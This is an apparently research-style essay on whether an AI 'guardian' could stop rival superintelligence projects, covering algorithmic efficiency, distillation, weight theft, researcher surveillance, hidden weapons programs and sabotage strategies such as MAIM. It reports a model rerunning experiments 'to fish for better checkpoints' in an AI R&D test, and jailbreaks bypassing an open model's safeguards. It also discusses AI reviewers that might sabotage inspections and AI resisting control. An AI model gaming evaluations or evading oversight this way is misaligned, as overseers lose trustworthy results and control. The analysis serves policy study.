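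Suppose a dangerous model would take 10²⁷ FLOP to train with today's methods. Nobody knows the true number, but this is the highest of the strict limits that Koopmanschap and Barten compared. A site with 10,000 H100s, roughly the smallest that satellites can detect, would need eight years to perform that much computation. If the compute needed falls threefold each year, it will reach 10²⁶ FLOP after log 10 ÷ log 3, or about 2.1 years, and the same site could then train the model in nine and a half months. A rival that waited for better methods would therefore have its model in about three years, compared with eight for one that started today and never updated its methods.

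By the same formula, if the compute needed falls threefold a year, then in 6.3 years a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the most the draft treaty allows, would produce a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁷ FLOP today. To keep the limit equally strict, the guardian would have to cut it by two-thirds every year. After 6.3 years the limit would be 10²¹ FLOP, which sixteen H100s can perform in under two days.

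### Estimates from three to sixty

Newer estimates of g are mostly higher and vary widely. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated about 3.5. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines many tests into one scale of capability, estimated 6 with its main method and 10 and 20 with two others.

The highest figure, a 60-fold fall per year, comes from MIRI, the institute behind the draft treaty. For each level of capability, its paper *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* finds the models that set a new low for the compute needed to reach that level, and fits a line to their compute over time. A weighted average of the lines' rates gives 60, which means the compute needed halves about every two months. The median line gives 16, and the paper's overall guess is 20, with an 80% range of 2 to 200.

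Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, reviewed this evidence in February 2026 in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. His guess is about 10, with an 80% range of 2 to 50, though he says that guess might change from day to day.

The table shows how much the crossing date changes with g, starting from a need of 10²⁷ FLOP. The two targets are 10²⁶ FLOP and 2 × 10²³ FLOP, which is what sixteen H100s can perform in a year.

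| g per year | Where it comes from | Years until 10²⁶ FLOP is enough | Years until 2 × 10²³ FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Rahman's assumption for a world under the treaty | 5.7 | 21 |
| 3 | Ho and colleagues | 2.1 | 7.8 |
| 6 | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main method | 1.3 | 4.8 |
| 10 | Epoch AI, Ho's guess | 1.0 | 3.7 |
| 20 | MIRI, overall guess | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| 60 | MIRI, weighted average | 0.6 | 2.1 |

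The estimates disagree partly because developers rarely publish how much compute they used, which leaves very little data. A few odd pairs of models can then produce absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well, and used around a fifth of the training compute. If the compute needed kept falling at that rate for a year, it would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million. Most estimates also assume that all developers have equally good methods at any given time, which Ho admits is clearly false. Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting for this could lower the rate of progress estimated in one of Ho's papers by as much as a factor of nine.

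The studies also measure different things. The 2024 figure covers only pre-training, the first phase, in which a model learns from a large body of text, while Ho's guess of 10 includes the later training that teaches skills such as reasoning. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three figures of between about 3 and 4, but they confirm one another less than they seem to, because one is for pre-training, one is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, and the third, from *The Price of Progress* (2025), is for the cost of running finished models.

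A recent example from a single developer is near the low end. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* reports that the model turns compute into capability about 2.5 times as efficiently as Kimi K2, released a year earlier. According to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, one of the changes, a new way of passing information between layers, matched the old design with 20% less training compute. That is only a 1.25-fold gain, so Moonshot had to combine several such improvements to reach 2.5.

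### Gains that appear only at large scale

The formula assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a large one, but some methods save a larger proportion in larger runs. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of a method that cuts the compute needed by a factor of 2 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and by a factor of 1,000 at 10²⁵ FLOP.

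*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) tested this by comparing the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the older LSTM. The Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. If the trend continues, the saving at 10²³ FLOP would exceed 20,000-fold. The paper attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes, the switch to the Transformer and a better balance between model size and training data. Much of the progress that looked like a steady stream of inventions may therefore have come from developers applying a few old ones to ever larger training runs.

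This would help a guardian, since a rival confined to small runs would miss most of the gains. It mainly affects the last column of the table, where the compute a rival needs has to fall a long way. It matters less for the drop from 10²⁷ to 10²⁶ FLOP, because runs of both sizes are very large.

The evidence is thin, though. The largest experiments used about 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the result at 10²³ extrapolates the trend to 100,000 times as much compute. Ho also points out that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data explains this more easily.

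*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) raises the possibility that researchers found methods that suit large runs because their compute kept growing. If compute stopped growing for a long time, they might look for methods that get more out of small runs, as university groups already do. A guardian that keeps chips scarce could therefore push research toward the methods a hidden site needs.

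### Avoiding the training bill

The simplest way for a rival to avoid repeating training that somebody else has already done is to download a model with open weights. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated that on December 3 the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average lag of four months between January and May 2026.

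How far open models lag depends on the test. In October, Epoch AI put the lag at 6–7 months for cybersecurity, as Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of 4–6 months on tests with public questions but 8–10 months on tests with private ones, which suggests that developers tune their models to the questions they can see.

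Even half a year is a short time for a guardian that wants to keep an ability from spreading. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because it could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. Five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, reported that an open-weight model from Z.AI could do so too, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64–100% of simulated tests. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.AI, but a US government center had also published an assessment that rated the model's cyber abilities highly.

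The companies that make these models have much less compute than the leaders. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers Z.AI and MiniMax combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). The Next Web, citing Bloomberg, reported that Moonshot trained Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, on 20,000 Nvidia chips in Alibaba's cloud. Sources identified them as H200s, which Alibaba denies. An H200 does arithmetic as fast as an H100, so if the sources are right, the cluster was only twice the size of a site at the detection floor and could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in under five months. Moonshot also had some access to newer chips through Southeast Asia.

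Another shortcut is distillation, training a model on the outputs of a better one. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the training compute. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation reduces the compute needed for a broad range of abilities several-fold, though probably less than tenfold. With g = 3, a fivefold reduction would make 10²⁶ FLOP enough after about 8 months instead of 25.

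It is hard to know how much of the open models' success comes from distillation. A White House official accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model to train K3, but gave no evidence. Moonshot says the gains came from its own designs. 佘 (2026) argues in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* that K3.1 Pro supports Moonshot's account, because it improved on K3 after American companies strengthened their defenses against distillation.

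Distillation works only if a suitable teacher exists, and the student usually ends up weaker. DeepSeek's R1 scored 71.5% on a set of graduate-level science questions. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. Distillation and open weights can therefore bring a rival close to the best existing model with little compute, but they can't supply a superintelligence that nobody has built. The rival would need its own compute to close the remaining gap.

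A rival that steals a model's weights doesn't need the compute used to train it. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organization RAND listed 38 kinds of attack that could expose weights. At one byte per parameter, a model the size of Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, takes up 2.8 terabytes and fits on a portable drive. The thief would still need about 35 H100s to hold it in memory, more than the draft treaty allows at an undeclared site. But the amount of hardware needed to run a model of a given quality is also falling. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards matched the best models within a year of their release.

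If the guardian were the most capable AI in the world, it would be the best one for a rival to steal. With a copy, the rival would have an equally intelligent system without having to train one, and the guardian's only advantage would be its resources.

### The brain as a lower limit

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, while a single Nvidia H100 chip can draw 700. Human-level intelligence is therefore possible on far less power than one such chip uses, although nobody knows how to get it from a computer that efficiently.

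In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith compared several ways of estimating the brain's computing power. One starts from the 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals that cross the brain's synapses each second. If a computer needs between 1 and 100 FLOP to do the work of each signal, the total is between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, about the speed of one H100, was more likely than not to be enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software. He thought there was less than a 10% chance that it would take more than 10²¹.

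At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, a brain performs about 10²⁴ FLOP in its first 30 years, which is also the draft treaty's limit for all training. If a computer could learn as efficiently as a person, a training run within that limit could produce a human-level AI.

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies brain-like AI, thinks the requirement is probably even lower. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he argued that about 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, roughly what a gaming graphics card provides, would probably be enough for a human-level AI that thinks at human speed. His reason is that a computer only has to run the learning algorithm that neurons carry out, without simulating every neuron. Thirty years at that speed comes to 10²³ FLOP. Sixteen H100s could perform that in six months, and they would be too few to detect by satellite or power meter.

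Nobody has this algorithm yet. Carlsmith's estimate assumes the right software, which he warns may be very hard to create. A baby's brain also doesn't start from nothing, since evolution spent hundreds of millions of years shaping it. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of AI timelines put the compute needed to repeat that process at around 10⁴¹ FLOP, far beyond anyone's reach. That estimate may be much too high, because engineers don't have to search as blindly as evolution did, and the human genome is too small to store much detailed knowledge.

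A single human-level AI would also be far less capable than a superintelligence, though it could help with the research needed to build one. If Byrnes is right, chip controls can delay a rival only until somebody finds the algorithm.

### Finding better methods takes compute too

A chip shortage also slows a rival's research. Epoch AI reports that most compute spending at AI companies goes to experiments. Even MiniMax and Z.AI, which can copy ideas from the leaders, spend much more on experiments than on final training runs. The experiments have to be large because many ideas that work in a small model fail in a big one. This may be why some of the most important advances, including language models based on the Transformer and models that reason before answering, came from Google and OpenAI.

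Whitfill, Snodin and Becker model research as depending on compute in this way. In their model, if compute grows half as fast, the length of the tasks that AI can complete also grows half as fast. If the same held for training efficiency, g would fall from 3 to about 1.7, and the compute a rival needs would take 4.2 years to fall to 10²⁶ FLOP instead of 2.1.

If AI does the research, each gain in efficiency could help produce the next. Economists of AI describe this feedback with a number r, where each doubling of total research effort to date multiplies efficiency by 2ʳ. If r is above 1, better AI adds enough research effort to make the next improvement come sooner, and progress speeds up without any new chips. Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1.

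Ho thinks these estimates understate r by assuming that efficiency has been rising only threefold a year, and overstate it by crediting researchers with gains that came from larger training runs. On balance he expects limited compute to hold back runaway progress, but he gives roughly a 15% chance to an efficiency improvement of about 100,000-fold in one year. That would reduce a requirement of 10²⁷ FLOP to 10²² FLOP, which sixteen H100s can perform in 18 days.

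People who expect a runaway reply that AI systems doing research could find methods that human researchers have missed, or make better training data, and that this work may depend less on large training runs. Some of it can be done with small experiments. Prime Intellect had AI agents look for faster ways to train a model with only 124 million parameters, and the changes that worked best were to the procedure that adjusts the weights. But a rival without much compute would struggle to find out whether such improvements carry over to models thousands of times larger.

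The evidence so far is mixed. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026. OpenAI said this coincided with more use of its coding agent and more available compute, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. The same month, METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) examined seven long-running records of algorithmic efficiency and found no clear speed-up, although AI had contributed to two of them.

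Owen and Bye (2026) of Epoch AI tested the whole process more directly in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* They gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a training method, then compared the results with a method that human researchers had published after the models' training data ended. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for its slower training, apparently by reusing older ideas. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical runs until chance produced a better score, and Fable 5 privately described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

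Sixteen chips could supply 3,000 chip-hours in about eight days, so a hidden project could easily run this experiment. The agents mainly lacked good ideas and the ability to carry them out. Newer models that already knew the human method still failed to match it fully. The test used only one problem and doesn't show whether more compute would have helped. Owen and Bye say that recent models score far better than models would have a year earlier, so a guardian shouldn't count on this weakness lasting.

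A July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress* argues that millions of AI researchers, even very capable ones, could also have trouble dividing up the work and recombining the results. If so, having many chips would help a guardian less than one might expect, because the extra researchers it could run would face the same problem.

### Restricting research and publication

The draft treaty is meant to lower g directly by restricting research on more efficient training. If the restrictions worked as well as Rahman assumes, and g fell from 3 to 1.5, the compute a rival needs would take 5.7 years to fall to 10²⁶ FLOP instead of 2.1. Few other measures could give the guardian that much extra time.

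Methods are harder to control than chips because they aren't physical objects, need no factory and can be copied almost for free. A thousand smuggled chips add 10% to the computing power of one site that already has 10,000, while a leaked method that halves the compute needed is worth as much as doubling the chips at every hidden site in the world. If g were 1.5, the compute a rival needs would take 5.7 years to fall by a factor of ten, but a leaked method that saved the same amount would give the rival that reduction at once.

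Secrecy slows the spread of ideas but often doesn't stop it. Epoch AI describes how a small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. Several other developers built reasoning models within months of OpenAI releasing its first. Knowing that something is possible can be enough to make others work out how to do it. Work published before a ban on publication also remains available.

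Inspectors would struggle to decide which projects count as efficiency research, because a more efficient way to train a medical model may work equally well for a dangerous one. A researcher can also develop an idea on paper and test it on a few chips, so inspectors couldn't find the work by looking for large buildings, and the guardian would have to watch the researchers.

The guardian also couldn't measure how well the restrictions were working, because that depends on the value of g for the best secret methods, and it would see only the public ones. It could run its own efficiency research in a secure laboratory to learn how little compute a rival might need, but any method it discovered could leak.

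## Surveillance of people and research

As the compute needed for a dangerous AI falls, a guardian learns less from watching chips and buildings. Research becomes hard to detect first, because testing an idea takes much less hardware than training a large model. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop. The draft treaty lets anyone keep sixteen without declaring them, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of eight in the world.

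The people who can do this research are easier to find than the chips, because they take years to train and most have published papers or worked for well-known companies. A guardian could keep track of everyone able to build a dangerous AI if there were only a few thousand of them, but it would have to watch the whole population if almost anyone could do it.

### Bostrom's panopticon

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), considers what it would take to watch everyone. He hypothesizes that at some level of technology, the devastation of civilization becomes extremely likely unless governments get much better at preventing it. He imagines that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Nobody could remove those materials from the world, and threats of punishment wouldn't deter everyone. If one person in a million wanted to destroy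 a city, there would be about 8,000 such people. The authorities would have to stop each of them before they finished a bomb.

Bostrom illustrates this with a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. AI interprets the pictures and sound in real time and passes anything suspicious to a human officer, who can question the wearer, ask for a better view, or send police or a drone. People may take the tag off only in places with enough other sensors.

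The system blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until an investigation needs them. People and AI watch the officers for abuse. In one variation, 100 randomly chosen citizens view anonymous footage, and the authorities see it only if at least ten of the citizens vote to investigate. Bostrom calls the device a "freedom tag" and says he chose the Orwellian name on purpose.

He calculates that monitoring the whole world would take less than 1% of global GDP if the system cost $140 per person per year. For today's 8.2 billion people, that is about $1.15 trillion a year. He uses $140 as an example of an affordable price and doesn't estimate the actual cost. He thinks the system could pay for itself by nearly eliminating many kinds of crime.

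Superintelligence fits this argument awkwardly. Bostrom mentions the race to build it as an example of a different problem, in which a few powerful actors have strong reasons to take risks that endanger everyone. He is less sure that domestic surveillance would help there, and the government running the cameras might be the one building the AI. His argument for the panopticon applies to AI only if small groups become able to build something dangerous. Even people who don't want destruction might then build it, sincerely believing it was safe, so the guardian could have many more people to stop than Bostrom's one in a million.

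### Watching fewer people

Proposals for verifying AI agreements would monitor a much smaller group. Scher and colleagues estimate the size of several groups that might matter. The table lists their estimates and adds the number of interviewers needed and the cost of Bostrom's system at $140 per person. The number of interviewers assumes that each person is seen twice a year and that one interviewer can do 200 interviews a year.

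| Group | Approximate size | Interviewers | Panopticon cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical staff at top AI companies | 5,000 | 50 | $700,000 |
| People attending top AI conferences | 70,000 | 700 | $9.8 million |
| Employees of the main chip companies | 1 million | 10,000 | $140 million |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Around 10 million | 100,000 | $1.4 billion |
| Everyone | 8.2 billion | 82 million | $1.15 trillion |

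Scher thinks tens of thousands is a reasonable estimate of the number of researchers who matter. Interviewing all of them would be a modest task for an international agency and would not require anyone to wear a camera.

The draft treaty would also track the employment of people with experience in restricted research. If a dozen specialists left their jobs at about the same time and gave vague accounts of their new ones, investigators would know whom to investigate first. Governments could also offer these people other work. The International Science and Technology Center, established in 1994, kept former Soviet weapons scientists employed on peaceful projects to make them less tempted to sell their skills.

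Informants can reveal things that no sensor can detect. The US Securities and Exchange Commission has paid whistleblowers more than $2 billion since 2010. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* describes a case in which three people earned $83 million for revealing that the bank Merrill Lynch had misused customers' money. These rewards come out of penalties that offenders pay, and a secret government laboratory might never pay one, so the guardian would need another source of money. Scher and colleagues would also offer asylum to informants and their families. They warn that governments may see cash rewards as paying citizens to betray their country.

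A government can stop its scientists from contacting outsiders, but regular in-person interviews would at least give them a chance to talk. Scher and Thiergart recommend holding these interviews in neutral places, and they think interviews and whistleblower programs could both be ready in less than a year. Lie detectors would add little, since no one has established that they work for screening, though Scher thinks a weak signal could still prompt further investigation. Undercover operations may be more useful, because if inspectors sometimes pose as recruiters for a secret project, researchers will have reason to distrust real recruiters.

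Banks already report suspicious transactions, and one such report in the early 2010s exposed an international bribery scheme and led to the seizure of more than $100 million. The same system could flag unusual spending on chips or specialists. It would work less well against small projects, because eight H100s cost about $250,000, an ordinary purchase for a start-up.

A tip is of little use unless someone can investigate it. The draft treaty requires a country to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours, but only if the treaty's Executive Council agrees by consensus. The United States and China would be the council's first members, so either could block an inspection of its own laboratories. The Chemical Weapons Convention does not allow an accused country to refuse a short-notice inspection, but no member has ever requested one.

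### Three programs that stayed hidden

States have hidden large weapons programs from inspectors and intelligence agencies for years. Iraq had promised not to build nuclear weapons, and IAEA inspectors regularly checked the nuclear material it declared. Exporting countries restricted equipment for the enrichment methods they thought most likely, especially centrifuges. But from about 1982, Iraq worked on electromagnetic separation, which uses large magnets to bend a beam of uranium atoms and separate the lighter ones, needed for a bomb, from the heavier ones. The United States had used this method during the Second World War, then dropped it as inefficient. Much of the design was public, and exporting countries did little to restrict the parts.

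The inspectors missed this work for about nine years, even though they visited Tuwaitha, where some of it took place. During the 1991 Gulf War, coalition aircraft bombed the main separation plant without knowing what it was. A defector and satellite images then led inspectors to the equipment. Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots as the inspectors photographed trucks carrying it away, and Iraq admitted the program in July 1991.

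The Soviet Union hid an even larger program. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned germ weapons but provided no inspectors. Soon afterwards, the Soviet government created Biopreparat, officially a civilian pharmaceutical organization, which employed tens of thousands of people and worked on diseases such as plague and smallpox. Western agencies suspected a secret program, especially after anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists believed them. The West did not learn the program's size until 1989, about 15 years after it began, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain. Biopreparat's deputy head, Ken Alibek, supplied much more detail after moving to the United States in 1992.

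In Iran, inspectors again monitored declared material while the important work went on elsewhere. In August 2002, an exiled opposition group exposed an enrichment plant under construction at Natanz. The IAEA reported in 2003 that Iran had been secretly developing centrifuges for 18 years, with designs and parts from the black-market network of the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan. Intelligence agencies did better with Iran's next secret plant, at Fordow, which they had followed for some years before the United States, Britain and France revealed it in 2009. It had not yet enriched any uranium.

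Informants helped uncover these programs, but they can also lie. Before the invasion of Iraq in 2003, a defector code-named Curveball described mobile laboratories for making biological weapons, and American officials cited them in the case for war. He later admitted he had made them up. A guardian that offers asylum and large rewards gives people a reason to report secret projects that don't exist, and acting on a false report could do as much harm as missing a real project.

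### How much of this applies to software

A plausible AI equivalent of Iraq's magnets is an approach that most researchers have abandoned, which a guardian watching for today's training methods could overlook. Scher and colleagues would let the treaty cover other approaches, such as brain-inspired AI, but they accept that this work might need only a few researchers and common hardware.

Good control of declared resources doesn't prevent secret projects. The IAEA aims for about a 90% chance of detecting a significant diversion of nuclear material. From this target, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) infers that inspectors would miss about 10% of undeclared enrichment. That looks too optimistic, because inspectors can measure what is missing from a known stock but can't measure anything at a site they don't know about. If one secret project starts every two years,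 about one would go undetected over 20 years at a 90% detection rate, compared with five at a 50% rate.

History may also make secrets look harder to keep than they are, because the best-kept ones remain unknown. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* gives two reasons to think that few nuclear programs are still secret. A bomb deters enemies only if they know about it, and new leaders may reveal what their predecessors hid. Of the ten states that have acquired nuclear weapons, only Israel and South Africa were slow to announce that they had them. Neither reason is reassuring about superintelligence, because a project would gain little by announcing a system it hadn't finished, and if it succeeded, the truth might come out too late.

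An AI project could also involve far fewer people than Biopreparat. If Biopreparat had employed 30,000 people throughout its first 15 years, they would have worked 450,000 person-years before the first senior insider reached the West. At one leak per 450,000 person-years, an AI project with 20 people would have about a 1 in 11,000 chance of exposure in two years. Rewards, asylum and open borders should raise that chance a lot. If each person independently had a 1% chance per year of informing, the chance of exposure in those two years would be 33%. At that rate, a project with 500 people would be almost certain to leak. Whistleblowers are therefore most useful if the guardian can force its rivals to employ many people.

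Software also leaves less for inspectors to find afterwards. Inspectors could examine Iraq's magnets and sample its uranium, but a researcher can delete a program or send a copy abroad in seconds. Scher points out that researchers benefit from keeping notes and records of experiments, so a surprise search of their computers could still find evidence.

### AI makes listening cheap

Mass surveillance used to require many people. In 1989, East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 full-time employees, or one for every 180 inhabitants, and even more part-time informers. The same ratio worldwide would require about 45 million full-time employees.

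AI removes most of that labor. A person who speaks 16,000 words a day produces about 21,000 tokens of text. At an assumed price of 10 cents per million tokens, an AI could read everything that person says for less than a dollar a year, or everything everyone in the world says for about $6 billion a year. Recording and transcribing the speech would cost extra, and video would cost much more.

Organizations already use AI this way on a smaller scale. Scher notes that many AI companies run automatic classifiers on users' requests to detect forbidden uses. Programmers also increasingly let AI review their code. In February 2025, OpenAI said it had banned accounts whose users were working on a tool to monitor social media for protests and, according to those users, report them to Chinese security services.

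Scher thinks automated review would be among the best ways to monitor known laboratories. An AI could read all the code, experiment records and research plans but report only possible violations to inspectors, to keep trade secrets private. Companies could fairly easily add AI research to the uses they already screen for, but proving to outsiders that the screening covered every computer would be much harder.

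### Understanding what it hears

Bostrom writes that preventive policing depends on how long the preparations take, how visible they are, and whether observers can tell them apart from legal behavior. AI research may take months, which helps the guardian. Encryption wouldn't hide the work, because the panopticon's cameras could see every screen and keyboard. But a researcher improving a dangerous training method looks just like one improving a harmless program, so the guardian has to understand what each is writing to tell them apart.

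This brings back the need for intelligence that controlling hardware was supposed to avoid. Scher says an AI reviewer must be skilled at the work, resist attempts to trick it, and not sabotage the inspections. It can also be hard for anyone to predict where a line of research will lead. If the reviewer flags everything it doesn't understand, false alarms will overwhelm the human investigators, just as they would in a search for hidden buildings.

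A guardian capable of reviewing research might itself be dangerous. Scher's measures include preventing the development of AI that can automate AI research, for example by limiting code to 5% of the training data and requiring a low score on tests of research ability. A guardian that could recognize an important new training method might score too high, so it would need an exemption from this rule as well as from the training limits.

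Scher's proposal to review training on monitored chips is less demanding. A hidden group that discovers a better method will want to use it at scale, and most of the large data centers will be under inspection. As with the draft treaty's list of approved techniques, the reviewer only has to recognize what is new, without working out whether it is dangerous. But the review can't stop a group from using a method that works well on its own hidden chips.

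### A rival with no employees

Scher observes that AI research currently requires both experts and compute, but that once AI systems can do the research, compute alone will be enough. Copies of an AI have no former colleagues to interview, no families who need asylum, and no salaries or job changes to track. A thousand copies of the same model might also all make the same choice about whether to report a violation, whereas a thousand human employees would probably include someone who disagreed.

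Watching AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than watching people. If the systems ran on monitored chips, a guardian could read everything they wrote. Scher and Thiergart suggest that countries could also agree to train their models to refuse to help break treaties. They think this is probably feasible for present models after a few years of research but may be extremely difficult for more advanced ones. This safeguard would not work on a model that a rival had retrained.

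Some human contact would probably remain, because somebody has to repair the machines, supply the electricity or rent out the chips. Those people might not know what they were helping and so have nothing to report. Against such a rival, watching people does little to make up for poor control of chips. For this reason, Scher considers secret data centers the hardest problem in verifying limits on research.

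### The danger of tyranny

The main political objection is that a system able to stop every secret AI project could also stop every secret meeting of an opposition party. Bostrom accepts that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and help an intolerant majority suppress unpopular beliefs. People who knew everything they said was recorded might become cautious and conventional even if nobody punished them.

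A worldwide system adds the danger that no free country would be left outside it. Bostrom warns that if a harmful ideology or a small group captured the world authority, it might never allow the experiments that could show people a better way to live. He also considers a ruler whose AI police force could put down any resistance. Such a ruler could commit mass murder without fear of revolt, though Bostrom thinks the ruler would often have less reason to.

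An AI guardian would make this objection stronger. East Germany's secret police depended on tens of thousands of people, any of whom could refuse an order or leak a document. A guardian that did the listening and analysis itself would need far fewer people. Anyone who gained control of it, or changed its definition of dangerous research, would command the whole system.

The system would still be dangerous if it were kept switched off until an emergency, because a later government would only have to switch it on. Bostrom calls this danger "turnkey totalitarianism". He quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who argued that compulsory cameras in homes would be hard to get rid of even if officials had used them lawfully for years. A well-run system could also inspire other countries to build copies without the safeguards.

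Bostrom first replies that the design could spread power among many people. Several independent groups would have to give permission before the system could operate, and each official would see only the information needed for a particular decision. He thinks this may be technically possible but doesn't say how likely it is to work. His second reply is that a frightened government might build a much worse system during a crisis, so building a careful one beforehand could reduce the overall risk of tyranny. He adds that some extra risk might be worth accepting to prevent a catastrophe.

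Bostrom claims only that the possibility of such catastrophes is one reason in favor of surveillance. He leaves open whether anyone should build the panopticon, all things considered. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* criticizes Bostrom, but its author conceded this point in a discussion of the essay.

Scher and colleagues, who support narrower controls, admit that governments could abuse the tracking of researchers, but they argue that "the default trajectory carries far greater authoritarianism risk". They expect that if a company builds a superintelligence that obeys it, perhaps one to ten people will control the most powerful technology in the world. Scher and colleagues would limit the authorities' powers to AI, divide control among several countries and make the system's operation transparent. Scher adds that some measures are much easier for a government to abuse than others.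 Protecting whistleblowers carries little risk, while software that records everything a researcher does needs much stronger safeguards.

Their argument is persuasive if superintelligence is close and would concentrate power as they expect, but weaker if the danger is distant, because the surveillance would begin immediately. The surveillance could also expand. If methods kept improving, ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous, and the number of people under observation could grow from a few thousand to millions. Scher and colleagues doubt that monitoring everyone's computers would be possible and say it would be morally undesirable even if it were, which is partly why they want to restrict research early.

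## Stopping a rival project once it is found

Finding a rival project doesn't stop it. Somebody still has to establish what it is and shut it down before the rival finishes:

time to detect + time to confirm + time to act < time the rival needs

Both sides of this condition are measured from the day the project starts. At 40% utilization, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about six months on 160 H100s and about two weeks on 2,000. Suppose the guardian searches every area once a month, takes ten days to confirm a suspicion and needs five more to cut the power. It then takes at most 45 days to stop a project, so it stops the six-month project more than four months before the run would finish. The two-week project finishes first even if the guardian spots it on the first day, because confirming and cutting the power take 15 days.

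If the guardian cut those two steps to five days in total, it would have about nine days to find the site. A monthly search has only a 30% chance of falling within those nine days.

Finding a rival project earlier helps much more than responding to it faster. A rival has to buy chips and prepare a building before it can train anything, so a guardian that discovers the site three months before the chips arrive can take 45 days to respond and still stop even a two-week training run. But the guardian then has to judge what the building is for while it is still half empty.

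Acting before confirmation can also save time. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) recommends automatic circuit breakers for accidents, such as groups of AI systems interacting too fast for people to supervise. Like trading halts on stock exchanges, these would act at once and reset quickly. For an AI that deliberately resists control, Gruetzemacher prefers a slower response, with planned steps of increasing force that are each properly authorized.

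### From refusing power to bombing

| Response | Effect on the project | Can the guardian undo it? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse chips and licenses | Stops growth, and stops chips whose licenses expire | Yes | Older chips keep running |
| Cut the power | Stops all work at the site | Yes | The rival may have generators |
| Sanctions | Make the project more expensive | Mostly | Slow, and the rival may accept the cost |
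| Covert sabotage | Delays training or spoils the result | Partly | The rival can restart from a saved copy |
| Open cyberattack | Disables cooling, power or software | Partly | The rival may retaliate |
| Military strike | Destroys chips and buildings | No | Could start a war |

A guardian that starts with mild measures does less harm if it has made a mistake, and it gives the rival a chance to back down. But this takes time. If the guardian tries three milder measures for two weeks each, it doesn't reach the fourth for six weeks.

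The first two responses require a government's cooperation to refuse the license or disconnect the building. If a government protects the project, the guardian has only the other four.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed the best-known plan for using such force in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), each major power would sabotage any rival's AI project that threatened to dominate the others or escape control. Fear of sabotage would discourage everyone from starting such a project. The name is modeled on mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side dares attack because the other would retaliate, but under MAIM the attack comes before the rival has finished its project. Hendrycks and colleagues think MAIM already describes the situation between the AI superpowers, whether or not anyone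 agrees to it.

MAIM assumes that the data centers that matter are visible and vulnerable. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data center from hypersonic missiles. Burying one would make construction take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and insiders and hackers could still damage it. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to preserve this vulnerability by agreeing not to fortify their data centers. They also want states to build them far from cities, spell out in advance which actions would follow which provocations, and allow inspections.

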